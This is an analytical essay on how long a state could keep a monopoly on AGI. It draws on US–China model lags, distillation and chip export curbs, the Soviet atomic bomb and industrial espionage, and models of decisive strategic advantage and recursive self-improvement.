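Individual companies lose the lead even faster. In Epoch AI's index, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median tenure of about seven weeks. Some of these changes may be smaller than the measurement error. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks later, but the uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide. Both companies are American, so a swap between them doesn't affect America's lead over China.

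### Why do the lags differ so much?

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes followers look closer than they are. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind American models, but CAISI estimated the lag at eight months. On one set of school mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

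The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Epoch's figure from four months to nearly eight. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting services, which may not run them as well as the developers do.

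The measured gap also depends on which skill is tested. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which relied on rankings by the evaluation company Arena. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the British and American institutes' joint test of its hacking skills. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to take full control, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. Both results can be right, but a government worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the joint test.

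In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi guessed that the model was about six months behind overall. He thought the lag was shorter than before, but that more progress now happened each month.

### Secret models and divided countries

Testers usually date a model from its public release, which understates the leader's advantage. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Epoch found Chinese models are about seven months behind on average. It adds two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often withhold their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the author's own estimate, which outsiders can't easily check.

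A state that built AGI in secret might never release anything, so outsiders would not know when the lag began, and rivals might not even know there was anything to copy. This is another reason lags measured among companies probably understate how long a secret program could keep its lead.

Companies are also imperfect stand-ins for states because a state could pool the resources of several companies. China's chips and researchers are spread over Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and others, which each train their own models. If the Chinese government put those chips and researchers in one program, it might catch up sooner than any of these companies has. The American government could do the same and get further ahead. Neither has tried this, so we can't tell from the figures which country would gain more.

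### Why are followers quick even without stealing?

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and meets less wind. They can read about promising methods in papers and blog posts, and pick up ideas that researchers mention at parties. They can also wait to buy specialised data and practice tasks for training their models, which suppliers often sell far more cheaply a few months after the leading companies have paid a premium for them.

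A follower also learns from the mere fact that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight model of this kind. DeepSeek didn't need to gamble on whether such training would pay off, because OpenAI had just shown that it did. If a leader must test ten approaches to find one that works, a follower who knows which one it was can skip the other nine. (OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek also distilled its models, so the four months may not measure the value of this knowledge alone.)

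Hiring researchers from the United States seems to help Chinese companies less than famous cases suggest. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research finding that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She says leading Chinese companies pay about an eighth of the American level, and a shortage of chips gives their researchers less freedom to try new ideas. Even a few returnees can bring home important methods, though, so hiring could still have a large effect.

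China also trains many good researchers itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work. DeepSeek has found ways to get more out of few chips. ChinaTalk doubts that this gives China an edge over American companies, which can run more experiments and can also use DeepSeek's published methods.

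### Does cheaper training help the follower or the leader?

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year because researchers find better methods and chips improve. Nobody knows exactly how fast the methods improve. The halving time of about eight months given earlier is a central estimate, and *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, which means a halving time of about six months.

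The difference matters a great deal to a follower short of chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and no way of getting more could not train the leader's current model until the compute required had halved four times. That would take 20 months at the fast end of the range, 32 months at the central estimate and 56 months at the slow end.

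Falling costs help rivals catch up, but they also help the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, by which more developers can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, by which every developer can reach a higher level with the same budget. The biggest spender therefore tends to discover new capabilities first, even while older ones spread.

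Suppose a leader has 16 units of compute and a follower has one. If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves for both, the follower can train a model that used to take two units, and the leader can train one that used to take 32. The leader still has 16 times as much effective compute, so more efficient training alone has not narrowed the gap, although the follower can now do things it couldn't do before.

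If Pilz, Heim and Brown are right, a state with the most compute could lose its monopoly on each system and still have the best one at every moment. That strengthens the case for a solo program if the exclusive prize comes from being ahead. It helps the leader less if the prize comes from having AGI while a rival has none, because AGI would in time become one of the older capabilities that spread. How long that takes depends on the lag.

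The Institute for Progress has estimated what the lag would be without distillation. Based on how performance has grown with compute, it calculates that a 16-fold advantage should give American companies a lead of about 13 months. The yearly growth rates given earlier, threefold for methods and fivefold for compute, give a similar answer. Together they multiply to 15-fold, so a follower that kept up with both would need just over a year to close a 16-fold gap. The institute thinks distillation cuts the 13 months by about half, to 6.5 months, which is close to the lag testers have measured. But it had little evidence for the size of this effect, mainly experiments that DeepSeek ran with R1.

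If the estimate is right, a state that could stop all copying would roughly double its lead. In the illustrative model, which uses invented numbers, staying in the joint project is worth 380. For a strong state with a 70% chance of winning, leaving is worth about 360 if the lag is seven months and about 375 if it is 13, so it should stay in either case. For a state that is certain to win, the longer lag raises the value of leaving from about 379 to 409, which makes leaving the better choice. Stronger protection against copying is therefore most likely to sway the states with the best chance of winning.

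### What happens when followers lose their help?

In late 2026 Chinese companies began to get less help from distillation, because OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says that testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%, according to ChinaTalk. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

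The American government also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Export controls had long limited the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them remotely in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from these chips.

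A week later, Reuters reported that Chinese developers were falling behind schedule. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so, according to two unnamed people (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters in The Business Times, 2026). One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

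The Moonshot figure is a forecast. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Commerce Department's 1 December guidance gave some data centres already serving Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. The department will decide case by case, so Moonshot might keep some of its access. The sources are also anonymous, and people close to a company may have reasons to exaggerate the harm, for example to win support from Beijing.

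Doubling the time between releases wouldn't double the average lag. If every new Moonshot model were four months behind at release and a new one came out every six months, Moonshot's lag would grow from four months to ten before the next release, and average seven. With a new model every 12 months, it would grow from four to 16 and average ten. The slower schedule would add three months to the average, provided that each new model was still only four months behind at release. China's average lag would grow by less than that if other Chinese companies released good models in between.

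Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives a similar figure, reporting in late November that the gap could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. It doesn't explain how this was calculated. On the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used combination of tests, the best American model by then scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index, and Chinese models did worse on the tests it added, so some of the difference in scores may come from that change.

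Because the two restrictions are arriving together, a longer lag alone wouldn't show which one caused it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Lin that they should affect different stages of model development. Developers use other models' answers mainly in the later stages of training, so he expects the crackdown on distillation to slow updates to existing models first. The chip shortage should matter more for the first and largest stage of training, on which new flagship models depend. The evidence so far is mixed. In the week of the Reuters report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model, while GLM-5.5 was late. That pattern looks more like the effect of a chip shortage, but GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule had been in force for only a week.

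The dates also help separate the causes. If Chinese models fall further behind before 17 February, while many overseas data centres are still serving Chinese customers, distillation is the more likely explanation. After that date, comparing companies should help. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall back furthest, rented chips had probably kept them close to the leaders. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. If the denial is true, the crackdown on distillation should hardly slow the company down.

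## How long did earlier technological monopolies last?

AI companies lose their leads within months, but they are not states guarding a weapon. The closest precedent is the atomic bomb. The United States tested the first one on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted 49 months. American officials had argued since 1944 about how long a monopoly would last. Some made an argument similar to the one for staying in a joint AGI project, which was that if the monopoly was going to be short, the United States should trade it for shared control.

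### What did the Americans expect?

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who ran American war research, sent a memorandum about the atomic bomb to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Historians cited in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) think Bush and Conant were alarmed by President Roosevelt's belief that the United States and Britain could keep the bomb to themselves after the war. The two men thought the Soviet Union could build one in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. To prevent an arms race, they proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation that would have access to every atomic laboratory and factory and every military facility in the world.

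In the *Franck Report*, sent to Stimson in June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago chaired by James Franck similarly argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940. They thought buying up the world's uranium would not work either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had some of its own. They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to catch up if the Americans kept working. They concluded that only international control could prevent a race.

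They also wrote that if no agreement was possible, the United States should put off revealing the bomb for as long as it could, to extend its lead. So expecting a short monopoly was a reason to share control only if others would agree to share it.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a much longer monopoly. In 1945 he told the committee advising President Truman on the bomb that the Soviets would need 20 years. He based this partly on estimates from American manufacturers (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). The president of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, thought the Soviets would take at least four or five years to build such a plant even with the basic plans. A Union Carbide executive thought they would need at least ten years to build a uranium separation plant like his company's. In 1948 Groves told the public that the Soviets would have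 needed a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects many of these forecasts. Some of them are set out here with the two from the scientists' memoranda:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied date of Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947–48 |
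| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years | 1948–49 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | 1953 |

Franck's committee came closest to predicting how long the monopoly would last. Bush and Conant were a little too pessimistic, and almost everyone else expected it to last longer than it did.

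People who knew more secrets tended to give longer estimates. Gordin thinks one reason is that Groves knew how much uranium he controlled. The United States and Britain had been buying mineral rights around the world to keep ore from the Soviet Union, and in a December 1945 letter Groves wrote that their group controlled 97% of the output of countries then producing uranium. But that figure covered only existing mines. Uranium had few uses before the war, so few people had looked for it, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful.

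Gordin also points out that forecasters often meant different things by "having the bomb". They might mean a working reactor, a first test, or a stockpile with aircraft to deliver it. Franck's committee avoided some of this confusion by giving separate estimates for overcoming the head start and for drawing even. Forecasts of when a rival will "catch up" in AGI could easily be ambiguous in the same way.

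### How did the Soviet Union catch up?

By October 1941, Soviet intelligence had a British report explaining that an atomic bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation, according to David Holloway, author of the standard history of the Soviet bomb, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 but turned it into a crash program only after Hiroshima. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

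The most important known spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1944 with the British delegation. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He was not alone. David Greenglass also passed on secrets from Los Alamos, and in 2019 historians identified another spy there, Oscar Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Groves's security staff read mail and listened to telephone calls, but they caught none of the spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*

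The stolen information helped the Soviets avoid dead ends. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, learned from it that plutonium atoms split spontaneously at a high rate, so the bomb would need conventional explosives to crush the plutonium very quickly from all sides. The Americans had spent months on a simpler plutonium design before learning this.

But the Soviets couldn't simply build what Fuchs had described. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where the information came from, so he presented it as his own suggestions in meetings and seminars, and they then did the research themselves (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). His deputy, Yulii Khariton, had his team check everything in Fuchs's description in case it was wrong, the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995.

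Materials were a bigger obstacle. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Its scientists then found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton later said Kurchatov had estimated that this find saved them a year in building their first reactor. In 1946 they found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, which supplied much of the uranium for the early project.

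The dates suggest that the Soviet pace depended on industry. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, four years after the first American one. The Soviets then took about 32 months to build a bomb, compared with about 31 for the Americans. Having a description of a working bomb did not make this stage faster than it had been for the Americans, although the war had devastated the Soviet Union.

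Groves was therefore largely right about the obstacles. According to Gordin, Groves's mistake was to judge the Soviet Union by what its economy could do in normal circumstances. Stalin could force prisoners to mine uranium, strip factories from Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of a hungry population.

### How much time did the spies save?

The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported estimates that the spies together may have saved Soviet scientists about two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway wrote that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. On these estimates, the monopoly would have lasted about six or seven years instead of four.

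The spies may have saved the Soviets less time than that, though nobody can check what would have happened without them. If the Soviets could not have produced the plutonium much sooner, a team without Fuchs's description would have had time to work out much of the design while it waited. The spies' early reports may also have persuaded Stalin to start a project during the war, a benefit that is harder to measure. Holloway said in 2018 that Soviet physicists could have proceeded without the intelligence, though more slowly.

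The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison. The Americans tested their first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a similar design in November 1955. That three-year lag was a year shorter than the lag for the atomic bomb, even though spies had contributed little of use. Fuchs attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990) reported, but the ideas discussed there turned out to be misleading. Peierls writes that Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. By 1955 the Soviet Union had its own mines, reactors and experienced designers. A follower that already has the industry may not need to steal much to stay close.

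In the illustrative model, which uses invented numbers, a strong state leaves the joint project if the lag is four years, so two more years would not change its decision. Bush and Conant thought a monopoly of about this length was too short to rely on because they feared the arms race and war that might follow, which the model leaves out.

### Why did the short monopoly not lead to international control?

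Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the 1944 proposal to Roosevelt, who died the following April. In the summer of 1945 James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, wanted to keep building bombs as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Truman's advisers leaned towards Byrnes's view and tentatively decided that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements with Moscow.

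Groves's forecast of a 20-year monopoly helped this side of the argument, since a longer monopoly gives its owner more time to use it. But officials who accepted the long forecast could still favour control. In September 1945 Robert Patterson, the acting secretary of war, told Truman in a memorandum that the experts expected a Soviet bomb in four to 20 years. The important point, he wrote, was that the monopoly would end within 20 years at most, so the United States should try to prevent an arms race now.

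*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a State Department committee published in March 1946, made the same assumption. It proposed that an international agency take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, including uranium mining. The United States would have to give the agency its knowledge and eventually some of its plants. The report argued that this would only hasten the end of a monopoly that would "inevitably disappear". The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) added that the United States could release its information in stages.

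Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first. The Soviets abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan that December, and the plan went no further.

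The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even if Washington had correctly forecast a four-year monopoly. Stalin suspected that international control was a way of making the American monopoly permanent, and Peierls, summarising Holloway's account, says Stalin would not have accepted the plan even without the clause on vetoes. A short lag may have made sharing more attractive to the Americans, but the Soviet Union had less reason to accept a deal that would stop it from building a bomb if it could have its own within a few years.

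Verification was another problem. A paper for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the State Department later published, found that no realistic inspection system was yet in sight. Bush and Conant's plan for the bomb had relied partly on open exchange among scientists. In October 1944 Bush suggested the same open exchange for biology, hoping it would expose any large secret biological weapons program. Wellerstein (2012), in *Biological Warfare*, objects that a government can run a hidden program while its scientists attend conferences and lie to their colleagues.

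The failure is therefore weak evidence against the argument for staying in a joint project. The Americans had to give up a weapon they already had, working with a distrustful rival through a new organisation. A state already in a joint AGI project has partners and a working organisation, and by staying it gives up only the hope of a monopoly.

### How fast do industrial secrets spread?

The atomic bomb is a single case (two counting Britain, which built its own after the United States stopped cooperating with it), and governments give few technologies such high priority. Economists have studied larger numbers of innovations.

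In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies in 13 industries. He found that rivals typically knew about a company's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and that within about a year of its development they knew in some detail how it worked. Processes generally leaked more slowly than products, because a company can use a process inside its own factory but must sell a product to outsiders. The information spread through patents, suppliers, customers, conversations between engineers, employees who changed jobs, and rivals who took products apart.

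A rival that knows how a product works still has to spend time and money making its own version. Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured both in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), using data from companies on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Costs varied widely, and in half the cases the imitator spent either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had.

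If these averages applied to a program that took a leader five years, a follower that started when the leader finished would need three and a half years. A follower that learned of the program and started a year or so after the leader did could finish at about the same time. Hiding a program's existence may therefore matter as much as hiding its methods. But the figures describe ordinary commercial products from several decades ago, and companies had to estimate some of the costs.

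The best evidence on what a state can gain from industrial spying comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the surviving database of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service, which recorded well over 100,000 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West, each described by keywords. They used the keywords to match the information to industries, then compared the industries' total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, from 1970 to 1989.

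East German industries that received more stolen information later closed more of the gap with their West German counterparts. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the average gap would have been about six percentage points wider at the end of the Cold War without the spying. A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and industries already close to the West German level gained the most.

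The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that would have improved anyway because East Germany was already investing in them. The result held in many alternative analyses, including some that allowed for other channels of technology transfer, but it comes from a comparison of industries rather than an experiment.

Two decades of spying produced a modest gain. Assuming productivity in the West grew by 1.5% a year, six percentage points would be about four years' growth. East Germany was still far less productive than West Germany when the Berlin Wall fell.

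### When does copying leave the copier behind?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. A modern fighter aircraft has so many interacting parts that a small flaw in one can ruin the others, and engineers learn to deal with this through years of testing. Much of what they learn is never written down, so a thief who has the blueprints still lacks that knowledge. The thief also lacks the specialised suppliers and test facilities.

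Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. Britain's new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, entered service in 1906, and Germany had its own ships of the type by 1909. Germany could draw on skills and factories that its civilian industries already had. China has tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers stole large amounts of data on American aircraft, but China's J-20 did not enter service until 2017, and its engines were still a weak point when Gilli and Gilli wrote.

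Two cases can't establish a trend across a century of weapons, and Germany and China differed in many ways besides the complexity of what they copied. The J-20 also shows that copying was possible, though slow. The delay counts against the assumption that a rival catches up as soon as it has the files.

Soviet computing shows how copying a leader can keep a country behind. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base a family of computers on the System/360, which the American company IBM had announced in 1964. A large part of the attraction was that the new machines could run adapted versions of IBM's software. Mass production began in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. Soviet bloc factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives, and IBM kept releasing new models for them to copy. The decision also drew people and money away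 from Soviet designs.

The software moved across the Iron Curtain much more easily than the ability to build the machines.

### Which of these cases does AGI resemble?

A model's weights are more like IBM's software than like the blueprints of a bomb or an aircraft, because a thief with suitable chips can run the file as it is. Khariton's team spent years checking Fuchs's description, while a thief could test a stolen model in an afternoon by giving it problems to solve, though a hidden flaw might take much longer to find. Mansfield found that secrets spread through customers, suppliers and employees who change jobs. A program that sells its model has all three, and a secret state program would still have suppliers and staff.

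A lack of unwritten skill should slow a rival in training the next model, much as it slowed China's engineers. But a stolen AGI, unlike a stolen jet engine, could do some of the work of the engineers the rival lacks. This would help most in software and research, and less in factories, where improvements depend on physical equipment and repeated trials.

The need for chips is the most important feature that AGI shares with the cases where rivals were slow to catch up. As with uranium, a rival that has the knowledge but not the material has to wait. The American hold on uranium ended once the Soviets searched for more ore, but a country that lacks advanced chips has to make, buy or rent them. Making them takes the kind of specialised machinery and accumulated skill that Gilli and Gilli describe. A monopoly that depends on chips could therefore last longer than one that depended on uranium.

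It would still be risky to estimate a rival's delay from what its chip industry can do in normal times, as Groves did with Soviet industry. A government that believed AGI would decide its survival could take chips from every other use, pay far above the market price for smuggled ones, and keep factories running even if most of the chips they made were defective.

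## Could a lead of a few months be enough?

The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for 49 months and never turned that monopoly into lasting control over the Soviet Union. A state with AGI might need much less time. If it can secure a permanent advantage in six months, it loses little when a rival catches up in the seventh. This is the most serious objection to the argument for staying in a joint project.

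The state succeeds if its conversion time, T, is shorter than the time the rival actually takes to catch up. If the rival has the same chance of catching up every month, and takes L months on average, then

**chance of still being alone after T months = e^(−T/L)**

| Conversion time | Average lag of 4 months | Average lag of 7 months | Average lag of 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 78% | 87% | 98% |
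| 3 months | 47% | 65% | 94% |
| 6 months | 22% | 42% | 88% |
| 12 months | 5% | 18% | 78% |

A state that needs a six-month lead therefore succeeds about one time in five even when the average lead is four months, because some leads last much longer than average. Real leads may vary less than this. If every lead lasted exactly four months, a state that needed six would always fail and one that needed three would always succeed.

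A one-in-five chance can still be worth leaving for. In the illustrative model, whose numbers are invented, suppose that whoever is still alone after six months stays alone for ever. With a four-month lag, the value of leaving for a state with a 70% chance of winning the race rises from about 352 to 412, which is more than the 380 it gets by staying. That state should leave if conversion takes less than about nine months, more than twice the average lag. For a state with a 20% chance of winning, the value of leaving falls from about 332 to 292, because its rival is more likely to be the one that converts. (These figures keep staying at 380, although a joint project might also convert a lead over outsiders.)

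### What faster progress does to a lead

If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, a follower four months behind has a model that can handle tasks half as long as the leader's can. If the length doubles every month, the same lag means the follower's model can only handle tasks one-sixteenth as long. When the leader's model can do a job that would take a person 160 hours, the follower's can only do jobs of about 10 hours.

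Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, applied similar reasoning to military power. He assumed that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead becomes a lead of four months to three years. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

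Kokotajlo later acknowledged in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project that is 100 ideas ahead has a ten-month lead if its rival discovers ten ideas a month, but only a one-month lead if the rival speeds up to 100 a month. He compares the two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway one after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays the same number of seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from public discoveries, which push both cars like a strong wind, the gap in seconds shrinks.

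Kokotajlo still believes a lead of four months to three years would probably be enough. But he now thinks it would be very hard to keep a three-year lead while everyone speeds up.

The correction matters because the chance of conversion depends on the ratio of T to L. Take a conversion time of six months and an average lag of four, which gives 22%, and suppose progress becomes four times as fast:

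- If everything speeds up for both sides, including copying, the two times shrink together and the chance is still 22%.
- If only the leader speeds up, it needs six weeks while the lag stays at four months, and the chance rises to 69%.
- If research and copying speed up for both sides, but half the conversion time is construction that nobody can hurry, the leader needs 3.75 months and has an average of one. The chance falls to 2%.

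Fast progress therefore favours a solo program only if the leader gets most of the acceleration and can use it quickly.

Bostrom's scenario is an extreme case of this. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of his chapter on decisive advantage, a machine that became strongly superintelligent only months before any other might have enough time to deal with potential rivals. This is most plausible if the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, is shorter than the gap between projects. If the gap is four months and the takeoff lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before its rival begins. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for nearly all of that time.

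### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A state would be most likely to extend its lead in an intelligence explosion, because its AI would do the research while a rival without the model worked no faster than before.

AI companies say that part of this is happening. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But writing code is only part of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a common view among researchers that AI agents contribute to frontier research but make only the easier advances.

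Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They roughly estimate that in recent years, research effort has had to triple every year for algorithmic efficiency to triple. AI can replace that growth in effort only if tripling efficiency produces models that triple research productivity.

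A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch's capabilities index. For the feedback between better AI and faster AI research to sustain itself, each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so seven points would not quite double productivity. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

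The 9% is a rough estimate based on reports of how much faster AI makes people work, which vary widely. Technical workers in one survey put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's document on its Mythos Preview model reported about four times. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the estimate could soon be out of date.

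Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Researchers could run short of data or of chips for experiments, or AI might speed up only some parts of the work. If training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by half and then stops falling. That one-time gain could still matter to a state whose lead is measured in months, since a doubling of efficiency equals nearly eight months of progress at the recent rate.

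Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become much better at improving AI software without becoming much better at other valuable work. A state could then have a large lead in AI research but gain little from it in manufacturing or military strength.

Two members of the team wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, that the evidence for these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". This seems the right reading for a government too. The estimates are for the models of 2026, and AGI would by definition be able to do the research tasks those models still leave to people. But it would still need chips to run its experiments, so automating the researchers wouldn't guarantee an explosion.

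### How fast could a leader build?

A state that leads in AI might win without fighting anyone, by growing until every other country was economically irrelevant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines this possibility.

Normally a large economy and a small one that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more automated workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

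**output after t years = Y / (1 − kYt)**

where Y is the output a country starts with and k sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with 60% of the world's output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest starts with 40% and grows at 4%. After ten years the leader has 69% of the total, and after 15 years it has 86%.

To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader has to start with more than half of world output. If it has a quarter, as the United States does now, the other countries can trade with one another and outgrow it instead. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly take the United States past one half, but notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. A state that left a joint project with its allies would therefore be leaving the group best placed to outgrow the rest of the world.

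Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. AGI would be most valuable when combined with workers and factories, most of which are abroad. An American company might earn a great deal by having its AI direct German factories, but the new robots would then be in Germany, where local engineers could study them. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

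The leader would also have to build very quickly. Davidson considers a company that has the only frontier AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of factories and machines, against $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its factories and machines every month. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, though he later added that a period of rapid software progress might come first and make faster growth more plausible.

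A country would start from a better position than a company. But a country with a quarter of the world's factories and machines would still have to triple them to match the rest of the world combined, even if no other country added any. If its stock doubled every year, that would take about 19 months. To do this within a four-month lead, it would have to double its stock every 11 weeks.

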